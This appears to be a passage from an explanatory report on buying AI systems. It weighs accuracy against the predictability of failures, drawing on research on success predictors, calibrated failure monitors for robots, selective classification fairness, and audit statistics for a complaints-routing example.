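GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales, using written descriptions of each level. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual the question is and how much material it combines. A separate rating, from 0 to 100, reflects how hard it is to guess the answer. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has secretly moved might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative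 reasoning. To check the ratings, researchers rated 50 questions on each scale and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

For each of the 15 language models, the researchers compared a random forest that used all 19 ratings with a small Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions and with a random forest that used an older kind of text embedding. The data contained 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The researchers first split the questions at random, then withheld whole tasks from training, and finally whole benchmarks. The table shows averages that give more weight to the more accurate language models. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

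| Predictor | Measure | Random split | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Text embeddings | AUROC | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | AUROC | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Demand ratings | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Text embeddings | Calibration error | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | Calibration error | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.121 |

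The demand ratings were clearly better than the fine-tuned model on new benchmarks, but a buyer who looked only at AUROC on the random split would see no difference between them. The researchers think their predictor relied less on accidental features of the training questions. It also took much less computation to train, about 4 seconds on a laptop processor for each language model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama. But a buyer must pay for a language model to rate every new instance.

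The embedding predictor did worse than chance on new benchmarks. Its AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.852 on the random split to 0.398, so it ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success about 60% of the time. The design of the test may explain part of this. Suppose there are only two benchmarks, and a model gets 90% right on one and 50% on the other. A predictor that is trained on one benchmark and tested on the other, and has learned only the average of its training data, will predict 50% for the first and 90% for the second, ranking them in the wrong order. If the researchers pooled predictions from different benchmarks, this effect could have lowered all three predictors' scores.

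The demand ratings also became less well calibrated. The average gap of 0.037 is nearly twice the office's 2% tolerance, although it would be small enough for many purposes. The average also doesn't show how large the gap was among the questions the predictor rated safest, which are the ones a cautious buyer would accept.

#### A change in which model is the better choice

The demand ratings lost more predictive power for reasoning models than for the others. From new tasks to new benchmarks, AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the rest. This difference is large enough to reverse one of the earlier AUGRC comparisons, where lower scores are better.

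| Model | Accuracy | AUGRC, random split | AUGRC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| R1-distilled Qwen (32B) | 74.8% | 0.062 | 0.088 |
| o1 | 84.3% | 0.032 | 0.051 |

The distilled model scores slightly better than GPT-4o on familiar material, but GPT-4o scores better on new benchmarks, despite being 3.5 percentage points less accurate. The scores are approximate because they combine published accuracies and AUROCs. They suggest that a buyer who expects unfamiliar work may have more reason to accept a small loss of accuracy for more predictable failures. However, o1 still scores better than both models.

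The researchers give two main reasons for the weaker predictions. Many benchmarks combine demands in ways the others don't, so the training questions covered only part of the possible range. There were also too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail. The researchers hypothesize that wider coverage could make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar ones.

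Real work may also be harder to predict than these benchmarks because the researchers cleaned their data. They dropped questions that seemed ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, and later those where two automated graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer. These and a few other removals left 16,108 of the original 21,996 questions. This was a sensible way to reduce noise, but the complaints office can't discard ambiguous letters.

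*ADeLe*, Microsoft's article about the research, reports that the method predicts success with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, even on unfamiliar tasks, and can anticipate failures before deployment. The 88% may be an AUROC, since the preprint gives AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on the random split, and 0.83 and 0.82 on new benchmarks. If 88% is the share of correct predictions, a useful baseline for GPT-4o is the 71% achieved by always predicting success.

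### Guarantees on tasks a robot has not seen

Some researchers set a predictor's cut-off with a method that guarantees its error rates. The guarantee normally requires new cases to come from the same distribution as those used to set the cut-off, so it may not hold if the distribution changes after deployment.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. The researchers trained a small monitor on the model's internal activations. The monitor updates a failure score at each step and raises an alarm if the score reaches a cut-off. They trained it only on the steps before something went wrong, because a monitor trained on the aftermath may learn to recognise failures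 that have already happened.

They wanted to limit false alarms and still catch failures in time. FPR is the share of successful attempts that set off an alarm. TPR-early is the share of failed attempts in which the alarm comes no later than the failure. The user chooses a maximum α for the first and a minimum β for the second, and the method looks for cut-offs that satisfy

$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{FPR}\le\alpha\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{early}}\ge\beta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

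where δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. If the method finds such a cut-off, it certifies the run. The experiments covered 228 simulated tasks and 8 tasks with real robots.

The targets for false alarms and missed failures both held in every certified run, compared with 57% to 71% of runs with the competing methods. On tasks left out of the calibration, the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with 0% to 21% for the other methods. In the paper's abstract, the 86% applies to the limits on both false alarms and missed failures, but in its detailed list of findings, it applies only to false alarms. A buyer therefore can't rely on the figure as evidence that the monitor still caught enough failures, which is the more important target for safety.

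Even if a monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same after deployment, the share of its alarms that are correct changes with how often the robot fails. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and gives a false alarm on 10% of successes. If the robot fails on 300 of 1,000 attempts, the monitor gives 240 correct alarms and 70 false ones, so 77% of alarms are correct. If the robot fails on only 50, the monitor gives 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 30% are correct. Staff might then start to ignore the alarms, although the monitor is no worse than before. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore also calculate a bound on the chance that an alarm is correct.

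The robot study and the ADeLe study both tested predictors on new tasks that researchers had selected. Neither followed a predictor through months of ordinary use, when customers may adapt to the system and fraudsters may test it. A buyer therefore also needs evidence from its own work.

### Tests before the system goes into use

The office can simulate the arrival of new kinds of letter by holding out whole subjects. It sorts its 3,000 old letters by subject, such as loans, insurance and bank cards. It trains the predictor and sets the cut-off without the insurance letters, then measures coverage and the accepted error rate on those letters alone. It repeats this for each of the other subjects. The worst result matters as much as the average, because letters about next year's new product may be more like those in the worst subject than those in a typical one.

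The held-out groups should be broad. In the ADeLe study, withholding tasks lowered the AUROC of the demand ratings by 0.03, while withholding benchmarks lowered it by 0.09. If the office held out only letters about travel insurance, the predictor could still learn from very similar letters about home insurance.

These tests may also change which predictor the office picks, since a different text representation worked best on unfamiliar questions in *PredictaBoard*. If the office uses the held-out subjects to choose a predictor, it should save one more subject for the final test.

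The office should also split the letters by date. It could, for instance, train on letters from January to August, set the cut-off on those from September and October, and test on those from November and December. A random split puts letters from every month into all three sets, so it can hide gradual changes in what customers write about. A split by date shows how well a rule based on earlier letters would have worked on later ones. It can't show how the rule would handle a kind of letter that nobody has sent yet, so the office needs both tests.

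To test for deliberate misuse, the office can ask a few employees to try to write letters that the predictor accepts but Birch misroutes. Their success rate doesn't estimate the error rate in ordinary use, but the letters may expose a weakness that the office can fix. The office should keep these letters out of the data it uses to set the cut-off, because customers don't send such letters in the same proportion.

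The predictor should also be able to recognise unfamiliar instances. In the driving example, a sensor on the windscreen wipers would be enough. With ADeLe's ratings, the office could reject any letter whose combination of demands rarely appears in the training data. This would lower coverage and reject some easy letters, but Birch would no longer handle unfamiliar letters just because they looked safe on the features it was tested with.

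After deployment, the office should rerun a fixed set of letters with known answers whenever the vendor changes Birch or the office changes its prompt or settings. It should mainly check coverage and the accepted error rate at the cut-off already in use. Vendors don't always announce changes, so the office could also run a small part of the set every week. If the predictor depends on another model's ratings, as ADeLe's does, the office should also retest when that model is replaced, because the ratings may shift even if Birch stays the same. The office should add recent letters to the fixed set from time to time so that the test doesn't cover only older work.

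### Auditing accepted and rejected cases

Customer complaints are a poor measure of the error rate, since some people never report a problem. Each month, the office should draw 200 accepted letters at random and have a clerk decide where each one belongs. The clerk shouldn't see Birch's routing first, because it might influence the decision.

If the accepted error rate is 1%, the office should expect 2 errors in 200 letters. At 8.8%, the rate in the rain example, it should expect about 18. The actual number will vary by chance, so the office needs to decide in advance how many errors will lead to action. The table gives the probabilities of finding at least 5 and at least 8 errors.

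| True error rate | Expected errors in 200 | Chance of 5 or more | Chance of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 4 | 37% | 5% |
| 4% | 8 | 90% | 55% |
| 8.8% | 17.6 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

With a tolerance of 2%, the office could investigate at 5 errors and stop using Birch at 8. Five errors are too few to justify stopping, because even if the true rate stayed at 1%, a year of monthly audits would have a 47% chance of including at least one audit with 5 or more errors. Eight errors would be unusual at a true rate of 2%, so they are fairly good evidence that the rate is higher.

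The audit would almost certainly detect a change as large as the one the rain caused. But if the error rate rose to 4%, twice the tolerance, a single audit would have only a 55% chance of finding 8 or more errors. The office should also look at the total over several months. Two audits with 6 errors each are more worrying than one, because 12 errors in 400 letters are less likely to be due to chance than 6 in 200.

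Clerks should record the circumstances of each error. In an audit of 200 day trips, 40 of them in rain, about 16 of the expected 18 errors would fall on the wet trips, so sorting the errors by weather would point to rain as the cause. The office can also audit extra letters that look unusual, but it should count these separately because they would distort the estimate from the random sample.

The office should audit rejected letters too. Otherwise it can't tell whether the predictor has started rejecting too many letters that Birch would get right. Clerks already route these letters, so the office only has to run Birch on them without acting on its answers. In a sample of 50 rejected letters, Birch should get about 14 or 15 right. If it gets 30 right, perhaps after an update, the office may be giving clerks work that Birch could now do. A transport operator can't safely let B drive rejected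 trips alone, so it would need a simulator or a human driver ready to take over.

Comparing the two samples also shows whether the predictor still separates the letters Birch gets right from those it gets wrong. Birch's success rate was 99% on accepted letters and 29% on rejected ones. If the gap between these rates narrows, the predictor is becoming less useful, even if Birch's overall accuracy is steady.

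Random audits are a weak defence against someone who exploits a flaw in the system. If 50 of a month's 10,000 claims were fraudulent, a random sample of 200 would probably include only one of them. For an agent that pays refunds, the office should also search for groups of similar claims and limit how much the agent can pay without review.

### When to recalibrate and when to withdraw the system

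Recalibration is enough when the predictor still ranks instances well but its probabilities have drifted. For example, Birch might now succeed on 97% of letters with a predicted success rate of 99%, and on 90% of those at 95%. The office can fit a new scale to recent letters and raise the cut-off. It then has to check the accepted error rate on other recent letters, as it did before the purchase. Birch will probably handle fewer letters, but the office can stay within its tolerance.

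In the rain example, recalibration would correct the predictor's probabilities but make it useless to an operator who tolerates only a 2% error rate. The predictor relies on the time of day, which doesn't distinguish wet trips from dry ones. It would therefore give every day trip a 91.2% chance of success, and the operator could accept none of them. The predictor needs weather as a feature so that the operator can reject the 140 wet trips and return to a 1% error rate on the other 560. Until then, the operator can reject wet trips by hand.

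The office should withdraw Birch from all letters if an audit finds 8 or more errors and nobody can identify the group they come from. It should do the same if success rates on accepted and rejected letters have become similar, or if the vendor has changed the system and the office hasn't yet retested it. If someone is exploiting a weakness, the office should stop using Birch for any letters that could be affected, without waiting for the next audit. One error may also be enough to justify withdrawal if it causes serious harm and could easily happen again.

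Withdrawing Birch would send another 800 letters a month to clerks who now handle 200, so the office has to arrange extra help in advance. The office can bring Birch back once Birch and its predictor pass a test on recent letters, including enough of the kind that caused the trouble.

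## Deciding when to give up accuracy for predictability

If the office chooses Birch over Alder, clerks will have to handle some of the letters themselves from the first day. The argument for a less accurate system therefore depends on what happens to the cases it never handles, and several of the main objections are about those cases.

### Who handles the rejected cases

In the day-and-night example, System A gets 900 of 1,000 trips right, and System B gets 693 of the 700 day trips right. If a fallback gets a share *q* of the 300 night trips right, B and the fallback together get 693 + 300*q*. That exceeds 900 only if *q* is above 69%. With no fallback, A gets 207 more trips right than B, and with B, 270 people whom A would have driven home safely at night don't travel.

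The same calculation works for any two systems. If *a* is the accuracy of the more accurate system, *c* is the coverage of the other and *b* is its accuracy on the instances it accepts, the fallback has to satisfy

$$q>\frac{a-cb}{1-c}$$

For the complaints office, this is (0.90 − 0.80 × 0.99)/0.20, or 54%. Birch with a clerk beats Alder alone if the clerk can correctly route slightly more than half of the letters about several products.

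The seriousness of errors doesn't change the threshold, as long as the fallback's errors are as serious as the system's. But a fallback usually takes time or money. Suppose a correct trip is worth 1, an error loses *L*, and each use of the fallback costs *k*. The driving condition becomes

$$q>0.69+\frac{k}{1+L}$$

If *k* is 0.2, the fallback must be right on 79% of night trips when *L* is 1 but only 71% when *L* is 9, because delay and expense matter less as errors become more serious.

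If there is no fallback, let *d* be the harm to each person left behind. Using B only by day is then better than using A if *L* is greater than about 2.2 + 3.2*d*. A sightseeing company can cancel its night tours with little harm, so *d* is close to 0 and B is better once an error does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a correct trip does good. Leaving people behind does more harm for an ambulance service, so *d* is larger and B is better only at a higher *L*.

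The fallback may do worse on rejected instances than its general record suggests. Human drivers, for example, also see less at night. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Unequal Uncertainty* about loans and criminal justice, where models predict whether someone will default or reoffend. Some systems withhold the prediction when the model is unsure and leave the decision to a person, but that person can't see the future any better than the model can. The buyer should therefore measure *q* on rejected instances, using the people who will handle them.

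The 69% threshold applies only if choosing B creates the need for the fallback. If the operator already has drivers for 300 trips, those drivers can take the night trips from A as well. A would then get 630 of the 700 day trips right, and B would get 63 more, however well the drivers did at night. So this objection rules out B when nobody can take the cases B rejects and delay does real harm. In other cases, the buyer can settle the question by measuring how well the fallback performs.

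### Unequal rejection across groups

Letting a system decline to answer can raise its average accuracy while leaving some people worse off. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using models that answer only when their confidence is above a cut-off. They chose five datasets on which models were known to rely on a misleading cue. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, including some who are undiagnosed and untreated.

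The researchers divided each dataset into groups by the correct answer and the cue. The models had no access to these groupings. The worst group in the table is the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answers everything.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Background of the photograph | Rose and fell |
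| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Tube or other support device | Rose and fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Rose and fell |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, cutting coverage to half raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, the worst group was usually blond men, who appeared in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. The more confident the model was about members of that group, the more likely it was to be wrong.

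Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Rejection removes the answers with margins near zero. Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on 84% of the group, and rejecting every answer with a margin between −1 and 1 raises accuracy on the remaining answers to 96%. If the mean is −0.5 instead, the same cut-off lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%, because most of the remaining answers are confident mistakes. The researchers proved that, for symmetric curves of this kind, raising the cut-off improves accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and worsens it for one that starts below.

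A group can also fall behind without getting worse. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each model with an imaginary one that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads the rejections evenly across groups. Suppose a cut-off keeps 60% of all right answers and 20% of all wrong ones. With even spreading, a group with 65% accuracy would rise to

$$\frac{0.65\times0.6}{0.65\times0.6+0.35\times0.2}=85\%$$

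The real models did substantially worse than this on their worst groups. A second way of measuring confidence gave similar results.

Training models to minimise the loss on whichever group was doing worst worked fairly well as a remedy. It made accuracy more equal across groups before any rejection. Rejection then improved accuracy for the worst group on every dataset, though small gaps between groups remained on two. But this training requires group labels, which aren't always available.

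The datasets were chosen for a known fault, so they show that rejection can widen gaps but not how often it does. The study also used the models' own confidence to decide what to reject. An outside predictor trained on the group's past failures might reject more of the group's errors, but it could miss them too if its training data contained few members of the group.

#### Who has to wait

Jones and colleagues measured accuracy on accepted cases and left the fairness of coverage to later work. Suppose 200 of the office's 1,000 letters come through a debt charity, and 80 of these concern several products, as do 120 of the other 800. Birch's rule rejects 40% of the charity's letters and 15% of the rest. If clerks route rejected letters correctly on the same day, the charity's clients benefit, with about 1 error among their letters compared with 20 under Alder. If the clerks have a three-week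 backlog, the rule makes those clients wait far more often than everyone else.

Sargeant and colleagues examine the legal side of this problem in the United Kingdom. They measure a model's uncertainty by entropy:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability of one of two outcomes. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when *p* is 0.5. If a lender withholds predictions with an entropy of at least 0.9, it withholds those with *p* between about 0.32 and 0.68. The same rule can affect groups differently. Suppose applicants from one group repay 80% of the time, but the model has little data on them and predicts 65%. The entropy is 0.93, so their cases go to a loan officer. If the model had correctly predicted 80%, the entropy would be 0.72 and they would get the ordinary process.

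Sargeant and colleagues argue that this two-track process can amount to unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, because some applicants wait longer and depend on the varying judgement of individual officers. They think showing uncertain predictions with a warning is legally safer than withholding them, though it also carries risks. They don't claim that warnings lead to better decisions.

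Others have tried to change the rejection rule. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) check a prediction against known patterns of discrimination and against the outcomes of similar people. Their system withholds a confident prediction that looks unfair and gives the reviewer the reasons. If a prediction looks unfair and is also uncertain, the system reverses it without review, which some buyers may not accept. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence cut-offs harm small subgroups most, and proposes abstaining only where the data contain enough evidence to rule out both possible fixed answers.

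Unequal rejection is a reason for a buyer to calculate coverage, error rate on accepted cases and waiting time separately for each group. Unequal rejection counts against a predictable system if the people it rejects get worse treatment, but Alder's 10% error rate isn't fairer just because everybody shares it.

### Exploitation, rare disasters and misplaced trust

A dishonest person can use a known pattern of failures to choose where to attack. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that bad actors could use predictions of harmful inputs to exploit a system, but argue that safety researchers can use the same predictions to fix weaknesses before deployment, so the overall risk probably falls. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

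Rejecting the cases where a system is known to fail gives some protection against attackers. Knowing that B fails at night is useless to an attacker if B never drives at night. He needs an error among the accepted cases, and a system with scattered errors may have more of those. If Alder gets 10% of letters wrong at random, someone who sends 22 differently worded letters has a 90% chance of getting at least one misrouted. Birch gets 1% of the letters it accepts wrong, so he would need 230 accepted letters for the same chance. But, like the refund fraudster, he may be able to reuse a wording that works. He can also overload the clerks with letters that he knows the office will reject.

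The choice of predictor matters most here, because predictability is a more serious weakness when outsiders control the features the predictor uses. An attacker can't change the time of day to get a night trip past the operator's clock check, but he can easily rewrite a letter to hide the second product.

#### Rare and severe failures

A predictor learns mostly from common errors. It may predict late arrivals well but have no information about crashes, which have different causes and hardly appear in the test results. Zhou and colleagues note that modelling rare events takes more than extrapolating an average.

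Suppose an ordinary error causes a loss of 1 and a crash causes a loss of 1,000. On average, A crashes once in 10,000 trips, and B crashes once in 1,000 day trips. Over 1,000 trips, A loses 100 to ordinary errors and an average of another 100 to crashes. B loses only 7 to ordinary errors on its 700 day trips, but an average of 700 to crashes. The operator would probably not discover this from a test, because 700 day trips have about a 50% chance of including no crash. To be 95% confident that the crash rate is below 1 in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 trips without a crash.

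The best response is to predict severe failures separately. The operator can build one predictor for late arrivals and another for dangerous manoeuvres. Near misses are more common than crashes and can provide some of the training data. This helps only if the two have similar causes.

The objection also applies to A, whose good average doesn't rule out disasters either. But the objection still limits what a low accepted error rate can justify. If one failure could kill someone, the buyer needs a safeguard that works without the predictor, such as a speed limit, a cap on payments or a person who approves the action.

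#### Trust in the predictor

People may also stop checking a system they believe is predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that users may mistake increased safety for absolute safety. They propose addressing this through design and user education, and judge that the benefits outweigh the risk. Sargeant and colleagues cite many studies in which people accept a model's recommendations even when the model is wrong, and in which explanations make them more likely to accept, whether or not the model is right.

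Suppose a clerk checks Alder's routing and catches 60 of its 100 errors, so 40 get through. With Birch, she trusts the predictor and checks none of the 800 accepted letters, so all 8 errors get through. The office is still better off with Birch unless more than 40 accepted letters go wrong, an error rate above 5%. A rise that large is possible, since rain in the driving example raised B's accepted error rate to 8.8%, so the office needs regular audits to replace the clerk's checks.

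For rejected cases, the buyer must decide whether to show people the system's answer. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show it with a warning, which keeps information that may be useful. But Birch is right on only 29% of letters about several products, and a clerk who sees its suggestion may follow it. The office should withhold those suggestions unless a trial shows that clerks do better with them. A lender whose uncertain predictions are right 65% of the time has more reason to show them.

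### Should accuracy come first?

A related debate in medicine is about whether to give up accuracy for explanation. The most accurate diagnostic systems are often black boxes, meaning that nobody can follow how they reach an answer, so some writers want doctors to use simpler systems that they can interpret, even if these are less accurate. Opponents reply that medicine has always relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone understood how it worked. Confident explanations have also done harm. Surgeons treating women with breast cancer long removed far more tissue than necessary because they believed a theory about how the disease returned. Trials later refuted the theory. Opponents therefore consider careful testing a better basis for trust than an explanation, and they object that less accurate systems would miss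 more diagnoses.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, report that critics have called the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley and colleagues defend the preference partly by arguing that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. Even an accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors refuse to use it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

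The accuracy-first argument carries over to predictability when a remote clinic has no specialist to take the rejected scans, because choosing B over A then leaves some patients with no diagnosis. The operator's calculation for night trips applies to these patients too, and *d* may be very high.

Otherwise the parallel is weak. The critics of interpretability object to trusting a plausible explanation over test results. A success predictor doesn't explain why a system fails, and the buyer can test the predictor on new cases, just as they can test the system. People who put accuracy first in medicine also want regulators to restrict each system to the tasks on which tests have confirmed its accuracy, and want developers to look for the conditions in which it fails. A buyer does something very similar with B.

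Knowing how a system fails can let an organization keep the more accurate one. One neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than other models but rated patients with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care and fewer of them died. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct. If the asthma patients were the only problem, a hospital could instead have doctors assess them and use the network for everyone else.

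#### Waiting for a better system

Another objection is that more accurate systems will make the choice unnecessary. With a perfect fallback at night, B's arrangement gets 993 of 1,000 trips right, so A would need 99.3% accuracy to match it. If the fallback is right on 95% of night trips, A needs only 97.8%. Systems have closed gaps like this within a few years on many tasks.

The published evidence mostly favours this objection. The most accurate models also led *PredictaBoard* at most tolerances, and the few comparisons that favoured a less accurate system involved small differences. Zhou and colleagues give one reason accuracy and predictability may improve together. To foresee a system's failures, a predictor has to learn the parts of the task that the system hasn't learned, so a better system leaves it less to learn.

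Higher accuracy doesn't remove the need for a predictor of the system's failures. If a system's error rate fell from 10% to 1% and the operator then used it 20 times as often, the number of errors would double. People also tend to give better systems more serious work, for which they tolerate fewer errors. The buyer should therefore start with the most accurate candidate and try to build a good predictor for it. Giving up accuracy makes sense only if that fails, and a contract that lets the buyer switch systems later makes the decision less risky.

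### Approved operating conditions

Road regulators already allow automated vehicles to drive themselves only in conditions where their makers can show that they are safe. Engineers call these conditions the vehicle's operational design domain. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, covers cars that keep to their lane without the driver's constant attention. It originally let these cars drive themselves only at up to 60 km/h, and only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. In 2023, California allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer such a system on certain highways, but only in daylight and at up to 40 miles an hour.

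The UN regulation also requires the car to recognise when it is about to leave its permitted conditions and alert the driver to take over. The alert is useful only if it comes early enough for the driver to react. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop itself.

A buyer can widen approval as evidence accumulates, just as the UN regulation later raised its speed limit to 130 km/h. The buyer can start with the safest instances and lower the cut-off after several good audits.

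This is a good precedent for limiting a system to part of the work it could do, but a weaker one for choosing a less accurate system, because approval depends on whether a car is safe enough within its limits, not on how it compares with a rival that drives everywhere. Speed, daylight and road type are also easy to measure, whereas no sensor shows whether a question for a language model lies inside the safe region, so the boundary depends on a predictor that can be wrong. The precedent fits best where a simple feature marks the boundary, as the product count does for Birch.

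### Choosing between the two systems

The table assumes that the buyer has tried and failed to find a useful predictor for A. The tolerance is loose if A meets it on all cases, and strict if only B meets it, on the cases B accepts. A fallback is good if it passes the calculation for *q*, including its cost. Cases are stable if the kinds of instance, and B's success rate on each kind, change slowly enough for audits to detect the change in time.

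| Tolerance | Fallback | Cost of delay | Severity of errors | Cases | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | None | High | Low | Stable or not | A for everything |
| Loose | Good | Low | Low | Stable | B, with the fallback |
| Loose | Only A is available | High | Moderate | Stable | B on accepted cases, A on the rest |
| Strict | Good | Low | High | Stable | B, with the fallback |
| Strict | None | Low | High | Stable | B on accepted cases, with the rest left unserved |
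| Strict | None | High | High | Stable | Neither meets the need; compare the harm of A's errors with the harm of leaving people unserved |
| Strict | Good | Low | High | Changing | The fallback for everything, until B passes tests on recent cases |
| Either | Good | Low or high | Rare but catastrophic | Stable or not | Neither alone; add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the predictor |

The complaints office has a tolerance of 2%, clerks who can route the difficult letters, and customers who can wait a day for a reply. If the letters change slowly and the clerks can keep up with 200 a month, the office should buy Birch. If it loses the clerks, and an unanswered letter does as much harm as a correctly routed one does good, Birch is better only if a misrouted letter does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as an unanswered one. Below that, the office should buy Alder and accept exceeding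 its tolerance.
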